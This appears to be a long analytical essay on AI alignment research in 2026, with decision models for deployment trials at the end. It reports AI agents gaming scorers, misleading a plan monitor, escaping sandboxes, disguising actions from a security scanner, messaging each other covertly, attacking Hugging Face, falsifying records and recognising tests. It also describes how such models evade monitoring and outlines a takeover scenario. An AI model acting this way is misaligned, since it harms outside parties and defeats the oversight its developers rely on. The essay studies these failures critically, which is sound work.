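share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

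A model that rose from 60 to 80 percent on a test would therefore have closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third would score zero, so the agents could not succeed by fixing only one test. This mattered because improvements on a single test did not carry over to new tests.

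The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while the best idea from human researchers closed 20 percent. The 28 human researchers, who had at least a year's experience in AI safety, had up to eight hours to write down an idea. They could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. It does show that agents can try far more methods than people can, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 the researchers earned.

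The repairs may have made the models worse at following instructions. The agents could not submit a method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but the check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why all ten scores fell.

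Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. Most of these agents had rerun the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance, but others had tried to copy the format of a test or mislead the monitor that approved their plans. None of the methods chosen as best involved cheating. The researchers caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

They also tested a case closer to the real problem of a current model aligning its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The repaired model scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after full training. This is impressive for 2,400 training examples, although the score came from automated audits of the same ten failures.

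### What nobody can score

An AI researcher also has to decide which problems are worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the margin of error with so few pairs was about 10 points either way.

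Part of the difficulty is that the researchers often disagreed too. Their estimated agreement was only 53 percent before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68 percent after discussion, counting only judgements they felt strongly about, and to 77 percent when Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with clearly different scores. A reader replying to the LessWrong post about *TASTE* added that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and the model could not search the web, so neither had much chance to form a considered opinion. The test is therefore weak evidence about the limits of AI judgement, and better evidence that the field has no agreed measure for training a model to judge well.

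The experiments mostly suggest that repair works mainly for faults that people can measure. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures because tests for them already existed, and they accept that agents would have no target for a new or rare failure that had no test. A measure can also fail to serve its purpose. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that agents often raised a score while misunderstanding the question behind it. People who read the agents' long records often got the wrong impression too.

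Reward hacking makes this worse by making measurements unreliable. In June 2026 the research organisation METR tried to estimate how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software without help. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, the model so often scored well without completing the tasks that the estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, and METR dismissed them as meaningless.

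Repairing a measured fault may also leave related ones in place. After Anthropic made substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, its researchers explored a wider range of simulated jobs and still found harmful behaviour. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing safety research could lead people to believe that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if none of the agents means to sabotage the work. If people cannot tell good safety research from bad, honest mistakes can go unnoticed and end up in the argument for releasing the next model.

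The work by MacDiarmid and colleagues is a partial exception. Giving the model permission to cheat reduced several kinds of misbehaviour at once, so a repair that fixes a cause might also remove effects that nobody has thought to test for. But the researchers learned that the repair worked by testing for those kinds of misbehaviour, and they needed tests on longer tasks to discover that the ordinary repair had failed.

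### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, weakens that assumption. A model would need this ability to carry out the treacherous turn, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that the ability could make a deceptive model look harmless in tests. But a model may have it without any hidden aim.

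Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity or in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activity of the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Simple detectors reading this activity could separate test prompts from real ones, and they correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. The model's internal activity therefore already marked these tests as artificial, though the result did not show that this affected its behaviour.

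Later models began to say that they were being tested. In October 2025, Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised Anthropic's tests and told the researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. In a talk summarised in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn said that such remarks had risen from 1 or 2 percent of responses in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in an experimental model. By February 2026 the problem had stopped a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Apollo had found no extreme misalignment, but that the model remarked on being in a test so often that Apollo did not believe it could learn much more without substantial further experiments.

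There is also evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In their 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo edited the models' written reasoning. Removing remarks about being in a test raised covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent, *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports. Longterm Wiki describes an experiment in which suppressing this awareness inside a model raised misaligned behaviour from zero to between 1 and 9 percent.

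The effect of recognising a test varies. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* compared runs of the same test and found no consistent link between GPT-5's remarks about testing and its deception. A model might also recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway.

A simple calculation shows how much awareness could matter. Suppose that an honest model always passes, while a misaligned one misbehaves half the time unless it recognises the test, in which case it always behaves well. If it recognises a share *r* of tests, its chance of passing one is

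1 − 0.5 × (1 − *r*).

Suppose a dishonest model passes every test it recognises and has a 50 percent chance of passing any other. If it never recognises a test, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten in a row, so ten passes are strong evidence of honesty. If it has a separate 50 percent chance of recognising each test, its chance of passing all ten rises to about 5.6 percent. Ten passes are still useful evidence, because an honest model, which always passes, is about 18 times as likely to achieve them. But if the tests resemble one another, the model may be equally likely to recognise all of them or none. Its chance of passing all ten is then just over 50 percent, and running the same tests a thousand more times would hardly change it. Testers therefore need different kinds of tests more than they need repeated runs of the same one.

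Even a model that never recognises a test could pass by being careful. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether GPT-5 and three Claude models would try to sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It also measured how well the models could tell tests from real use. AISI found no misaligned sabotage by the Claude models, but noted that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success, which these tests might not catch.

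### What the tests of Astra found

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after pausing internal work on the model that did not yet meet the company's new security requirements. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, explained that a model at that level could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, nevertheless called it the company's most aligned model.

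Many people soon heard a more alarming account in a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers advice organisation. The episode said that Astra could recognise a test around half the time, and that the testers had told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Both statements have a basis in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, but the report's claims are narrower.

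Apollo ran six kinds of test designed to provoke deception or sabotage. Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 50.6 percent of samples at the highest setting for reasoning effort and 41.1 percent at the next one down. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, had reached 27.7 percent at that lower setting. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding work, the figure for Astra was 9.6 percent. These figures measure what the model wrote, so it may have recognised more tests without mentioning them, and it may sometimes have mentioned a test without being sure it was in one.

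Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and for two of them it had high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. Because the time was short and Astra was highly aware of being tested, Apollo believed that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned or misaligned. It did not report a general inability to tell whether Astra was safe. OpenAI released the model without strong reassurance from Apollo, but it also had results from its own tests and from AISI.

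Most of the results compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a forbidden system during very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
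| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |

For Sol on the first test, the launch announcement gives 48 percent, while the system card gives 55.4 percent at the highest reasoning effort. OpenAI deliberately made most of these tests difficult, so the rates do not describe normal use. The coding simulation is the most informative about normal use because it replayed 54,218 real tasks from inside the company. When a model judge had to pick the real record from a pair, it picked Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, not far from the 50 percent expected from guessing. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. That is fairly good evidence of an improvement, though tasks in which a model recognised the simulation without mentioning it would have remained in the comparison.

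AISI's findings were less favourable. It put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. The model sometimes went beyond the exercise and attacked outside software projects, deceiving their developers. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The system card does not compare these figures with those for earlier models, but a later notice from UK AISI reports that Astra made such unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

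This result contradicts the simple claim that Astra is better aligned, because a model can improve on most tests and still be worse in one important kind of situation. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted by the online AI publication Transformer, had worried about this. He was not encouraged when particular misbehaviours fell from high rates to almost zero, because this suggested that OpenAI was removing individual problems and leaving their cause in place. OpenAI says that it built several of its tests after training had finished and did not train the model on copies of the forbidden-system test, which counts against the cruder version of Greenblatt's complaint. But OpenAI did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks during training, and AISI's result shows that the effect did not carry over to every situation.

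Evaluation awareness makes AISI's result uncertain too. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacked only targets that it knew to be fake, the test would be much weaker evidence of danger. But AISI pointed out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits. A model that behaves recklessly when it believes it is being tested can do real damage if it is mistaken.

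### Why OpenAI released it anyway

To catch misbehaviour, OpenAI also monitored the model's chain of thought while it worked, and it extended this monitoring to all of Astra's public use with tools. But the system card reports that Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, and that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when researchers told it to try. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously, but that the model's alignment was the main protection and had no substitute. OpenAI was confident enough to go ahead because its tests showed that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions.

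The argument has some force if the alternative was to leave people using Sol, which misbehaved more often in most tests. But Astra was better at hacking, so each failure could do more damage. OpenAI's confidence in Astra's alignment also came largely from tests, and the model's awareness of being tested had made them less reliable. Monitoring was becoming less reliable at the same time.

OpenAI's first summary, *Safety overview* (2026), did not mention how evaluation awareness limited the alignment results. The company added these limits to the summary in the system card after the launch. On 9 September it also revised the alignment section to stress that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model will be reliable elsewhere. Transformer called the launch irresponsible but gave OpenAI credit for publishing so many unflattering results. It also quoted OpenAI's chief scientist,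 Jakub Pachocki, who promised that the company would not scale further if its ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level, which he did not specify.

Fewer visible failures might also mean that models are getting better at pleasing whoever scores them. A study announced on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page in July 2026 found that the reinforcement learning used to train commercial models increases reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever a model believes its grader rewards. More reward-seeking would make good test results easier to get and less informative, even if models had no plan beyond scoring well.

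In a post on 29 September, Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught some of the year's incidents, which arose much earlier in development. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would gain business from this, but the 2025 auditing experiment supports its argument for access, because the teams that found the planted objective had the model's weights and training data. Such access would also let testers compare versions of a model during training and notice when it first began to recognise their tests.

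## OpenAI's agents in 2026: one fault caught early, another found late

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents involving unreleased models. In the first, staff noticed a model taking unwanted actions, paused it and improved its safeguards before letting anyone use it again. In the second, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, and OpenAI found out nine days after the attack began. Both incidents happened at the same company within a few months, so comparing them helps show when trial and error works.

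### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work for very long periods without help. In May the company had announced that this model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI then gave a limited number of staff monitored access to the model, which misbehaved in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured.

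One example came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But the contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those. Its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, should have blocked the post. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one spent an hour looking for a way out and found one.

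OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. The model had published a harmless trick for training small models, but if it had published something dangerous, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what the scanner was looking for and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was not enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

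After pausing access, OpenAI turned the failures into new evaluations. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to do better. It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user reviews what happened. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

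OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment, and it largely was one. The company observed a fault, worked out part of the cause and made repairs before releasing the model to the public. But the evidence that the repairs worked is thin. OpenAI does not say how many failures occurred before or after the pause, how many situations it replayed, how many sessions staff have run since, or how often the monitor interrupted harmless work. The replays were also an imperfect test, because the model did not always repeat what it had tried before and because they covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about.

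The number of sessions is not given, so "several weeks" without a serious failure could mean 100 sessions or 10,000. If staff had run 100 independent sessions without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 10,000 such sessions, the limit would be about 0.03 percent.

OpenAI's judgement of what was minor is also open to question. In one case the safeguards missed, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage only because it happened to time out.

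### A test that reached another company

On 20 July, the day OpenAI published this account, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, intending each to work alone and without direct access to the internet. It had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure the agents' full hacking ability. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had also deliberately left out the new safeguards for long-running models.

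The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered how to leave one another messages through a shared software service. Between 8 and 13 July these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

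Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer.

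OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, most of them looking for clues about how the scorer worked. This was large-scale reward hacking, and it did not improve their scores.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained passwords and keys, and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

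The agents cooperated more than the investigators expected. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the group. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join it. One agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to private data, because it considered this manipulative. But ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

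About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The cases the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. But the agents had changed records that human investigators later relied on.

### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

OpenAI had several opportunities to stop this earlier. The dates below come from its technical report and the accompanying summary.

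| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes the first known unexpected file to the shared service |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices both this and the messages |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the messages, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | After the service breaks down, staff open a security incident |
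| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

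OpenAI's first serious response therefore came 54 days after the first message, and the company did not understand the full problem for another two weeks. Its staff had seen the messages in late May and again in June, but the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. In the loop of trial and error, people at OpenAI observed the fault but did not diagnose it.

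OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs should have led to a quicker response, but it does not explain why the staff on call in June thought the test could continue. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes the technical report for including almost none of the models' own words and none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. The employees' reasoning would be especially useful because the right remedy depends on it. If the staff on call thought the activity was harmless, they needed better information about what the agents could do. If they were worried but reluctant to interrupt an expensive test, OpenAI needed to change who could stop one.

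OpenAI's repairs in early July fixed only part of the problem. The company closed the weakness the agents had used to gain control of the service, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. It restarted its hacking tests two days after opening the security incident, and the agents were communicating again the next day. This resembles the "penetrate-and-patch" habit that Bliss and colleagues criticise in computer security.

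The tendency to look for such holes was in the model's weights, so rebuilding a service could not remove it. OpenAI reviewed the model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication.

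The agents also made changes to their surroundings that switching off the original model would not have undone. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model found keys from the earlier intrusion and used them to regain control of the rebuilt service. Separately, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research computers.

The attack on Hugging Face ended without OpenAI's intervention. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. Hugging Face then locked out the rest. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only after the later intrusion into its own systems set off an alert.

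Even switching off the models took time. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable 5 from every customer much faster. A model that customers use through one controlled service may be easier to withdraw than experimental versions spread across a company's research computers.

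### Why OpenAI caught one fault earlier

Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues say whether the long-running model took part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes the two incidents as separate. The dates also suggest that the incidents involved different models. OpenAI says it began training the main model behind the attack in May or June, and it had announced the long-running model's mathematical result by late May. But developers often train one model further to produce another, so the two models may still be closely related.

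Both agents were unusually persistent, found ways out of their sandboxes and tried to obtain answers they were not supposed to have. The outcomes seem to have differed mostly because OpenAI used and monitored the agents differently.

The long-running model had a small group of users, and OpenAI was looking for unexpected behaviour. In the hacking test, OpenAI deliberately encouraged models to attack computers. Tens of thousands of agents worked for up to several days while OpenAI's monitoring of their chains of thought was not running, although it already used such monitoring for much of its training and for most of its employees' coding work.

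This makes it harder to treat testing as the cautious alternative to trial and error. Developers run evaluations to find dangers before release, but testing a dangerous ability is itself a trial, and in this test the model reached real computers belonging to people outside the company. Staged release could not have helped, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model, and those people were exposed to it before any release decision arose.

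In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software its customers' models use reduced the tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That is encouraging, but a developer can't leave every safeguard on during a hacking test, because it would then not learn what the model could do for someone who had got round the safeguards. Stronger isolation avoids this problem, and so does monitoring, which lets staff stop a run without making the model refuse the task.

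OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This seems plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar kind of incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who received the June alert let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a very serious alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule may prove more important than the improvements to the monitors.

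### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The seven questions they agreed on with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the planned repairs would work. The messages from May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems were also outside their scope.

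The investigators could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove any information from their report that was not already public, though they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their main conclusions.

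The three investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves. There were more than a thousand, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

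Using a suspect, Sol, to examine the evidence is undesirable, but the investigators said they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. They checked samples by hand. Some of the central findings, such as the number of messages, depend much less on Sol's judgement than its descriptions of the agents' motives do. The count of agents that joined the attack falls in between, because Sol had to classify what each agent was doing.

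The investigators had planned to stay for two days. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them a much fuller set. They discovered only on that third visit that agents had successfully falsified records. If they had stopped after the first visit, the public might have received a much more reassuring report.

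A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argues that OpenAI should give investigators the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which examines plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants outside investigators to go further and find out whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether a developer's fixes address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight days after the two reports on the incident came out, so an investigation that long would have either delayed the release or finished after it.

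### Similar failures elsewhere

OpenAI called the incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. None of these conditions was rare on its own, though the combination may have been. More than a fifth of the tasks in OpenAI's own test were ones that no model it tried had solved, and it had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

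In May, METR had also published a review of 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's review, about 25 of the incidents involved deception, and in five the model's actions could have fooled users even on closer inspection. Models also cheated in at least 16 percent of their successful attempts at tasks requiring eight hours or more. The number of incidents depends on what people notice and report, so it does not measure how often models misbehave. But the review shows that developers knew before July that models often cheated on long, difficult tasks.

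Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic eventually described four cases, which it assessed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public collection of software.

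The people who set up the tests were partly at fault in these cases, since the models had received false information. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, often recognised that they were attacking a real company and continued anyway. Correcting the set-up would prevent an exact repeat of Anthropic's accidents, but it would have done much less to stop OpenAI's agents, which had found their own way onto the internet.

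Several companies had independent failures, so it is less likely that one careless team at OpenAI is the whole explanation. The failures also show that developers were relying on the same weak assumption, that a test environment would contain whatever happened inside it.

### A warning shot, and perhaps the last clear one

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and in some ways it was a good one, because the attack was serious enough to alarm people, but the victim survived it and OpenAI could still shut the models down. The company locked away the main model's weights and paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, on its latest models intended for release. When it published its report in late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also isolated its tests more strictly and required monitoring of all training and testing in which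 models at least as capable as Sol use tools.

OpenAI now also wants to change the models themselves, by rewarding agents for recognising that a task is broken and stopping, and by training them not to trust instructions from unauthorised sources. This is better than closing another hole in the software because it addresses why the agents looked for one. Platformer reported that the incident revived calls to slow AI development.

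The early evidence on these repairs is mixed. Astra respected restrictions much more often than Sol in OpenAI's tests, but it still sometimes attacked outside software projects in the AI Security Institute's simulation. Some of OpenAI's alignment work began before the incident, so it is hard to tell how much of Astra's improvement came from lessons learned in July.

*Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that people outside OpenAI know about its internal failures only because the agents happened to attack another company. That is probably right. Even without the attack, OpenAI would have learned something, because its own systems raised the alert of 19 July, but it would have had less reason to publish what it found.

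Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, fears the next warning may not be so clear. One part of her interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is titled "The clearest warning shot we might ever get". She thinks the incident went more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She worries that agents might soon be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control of how it developed later systems. By then, people might have no way to correct the problem.

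Cotra expects agents to become capable of the first step within about six months, which is not a prediction of a takeover by then. Her "halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure how close a takeover is. The later steps also require much more than the agents managed in July, when they misunderstood the scorer, got in one another's way and left a huge record of their plans. They were trying to pass a test, and there is no evidence that they wanted lasting control of OpenAI.

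But her argument requires only that later agents, like the scheming systems discussed in reply to Barak, become good at hiding before they become too powerful to stop, not that the July agents were close to taking over. The July agents made very little effort to hide from people, yet OpenAI took 11 days to begin stopping them. They had also already learned to falsify some of their records.

OpenAI's repairs would make a similar attack much easier to catch. They would help less against agents that deliberately hid from people, because the monitors depend heavily on what a model writes in its chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought already revealed less than those of earlier models.

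## Calculating when to wait: models of learning, delay and irreversible loss

OpenAI learned a great deal from the attack on Hugging Face, but another company bore part of the harm. A developer considering a trial has to weigh what it might learn against the harm the trial might cause, and several economists and philosophers have tried to model this trade-off mathematically. Their conclusions range from adopting AI over several decades to developing superintelligence quickly and pausing just before using it.

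### When an early trial is worth its cost

Suppose a developer could put a weak system into use now to learn something about a stronger one planned for later. In a very simple model, the trial is worth making if

*q* × *d* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Here *q* is the chance that the system has a design flaw that would cause a serious loss later, *d* is the chance that the trial reveals it, and *r* is the chance that the repair works and carries over to the stronger system. *L* is the size of the later loss, and *C* is the loss caused by the trial itself, including harm to users and any speeding up of dangerous work.

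The figures in the table are only illustrative. They compare a flaw that appears in ordinary use with one that stays mostly hidden and is harder to fix permanently.

| | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw (*q*) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the trial reveals it (*d*) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the repair works and carries over (*r*) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Later loss (*L*) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
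| Expected loss avoided | 168 | 9 |
| Cost of the trial (*C*) | 20 | 20 |
| Net gain | 148 | −11 |

The flaw has the same probability and does the same harm in both columns, but the trial is well worth running in one and a waste in the other. So people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about early trials if they disagree about *d* and *r*.

A trial that finds nothing lowers the chance of a visible flaw from 30 percent to about 8 percent, but the chance of a hidden one only to about 28 percent. A developer who felt equally reassured in both cases would be mistaken, and might release the stronger system sooner as a result.

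So far the only loss from the trial has been 20. If the trial could also cause the full loss of 1,000, each percentage point of that risk would add 10 to the expected loss, and the trial for the visible flaw would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 15 percent. This risk is close to zero for a chatbot that handles refunds, but it may be the largest number in the calculation for a system that could overpower people.

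The developer must also compare the trial with other ways of learning. If laboratory tests would already catch 60 percent of visible flaws, and a public trial would raise this to 80 percent, the trial adds only 42 to the expected loss avoided. Its net gain falls from 148 to 22, and a risk of just over 2 percent of the trial causing the full loss would cancel that gain. The case for early release therefore depends heavily on the quality of laboratory tests.

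### Waiting for news of a disaster

This small model treats the trial as a single decision, but a society can also adopt a technology gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) analyzes how fast it should do so when it does not yet know how harmful the technology is. In their model, every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, industries already using it suffer damage in proportion to its capabilities, and some cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

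Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a random time, so each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. In the numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40.

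An industry should switch to the new technology when

extra output now > expected rate of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × long-run loss from being stuck.

The left side grows as the technology improves. The expected rate of disaster falls with every year that passes without one, so industries switch one after another, beginning with those that would suffer least. Adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the industries using the technology could not switch back, and that the yearly damage would be between one and five times an industry's output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, every industry switches within about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, this takes almost 60 years.

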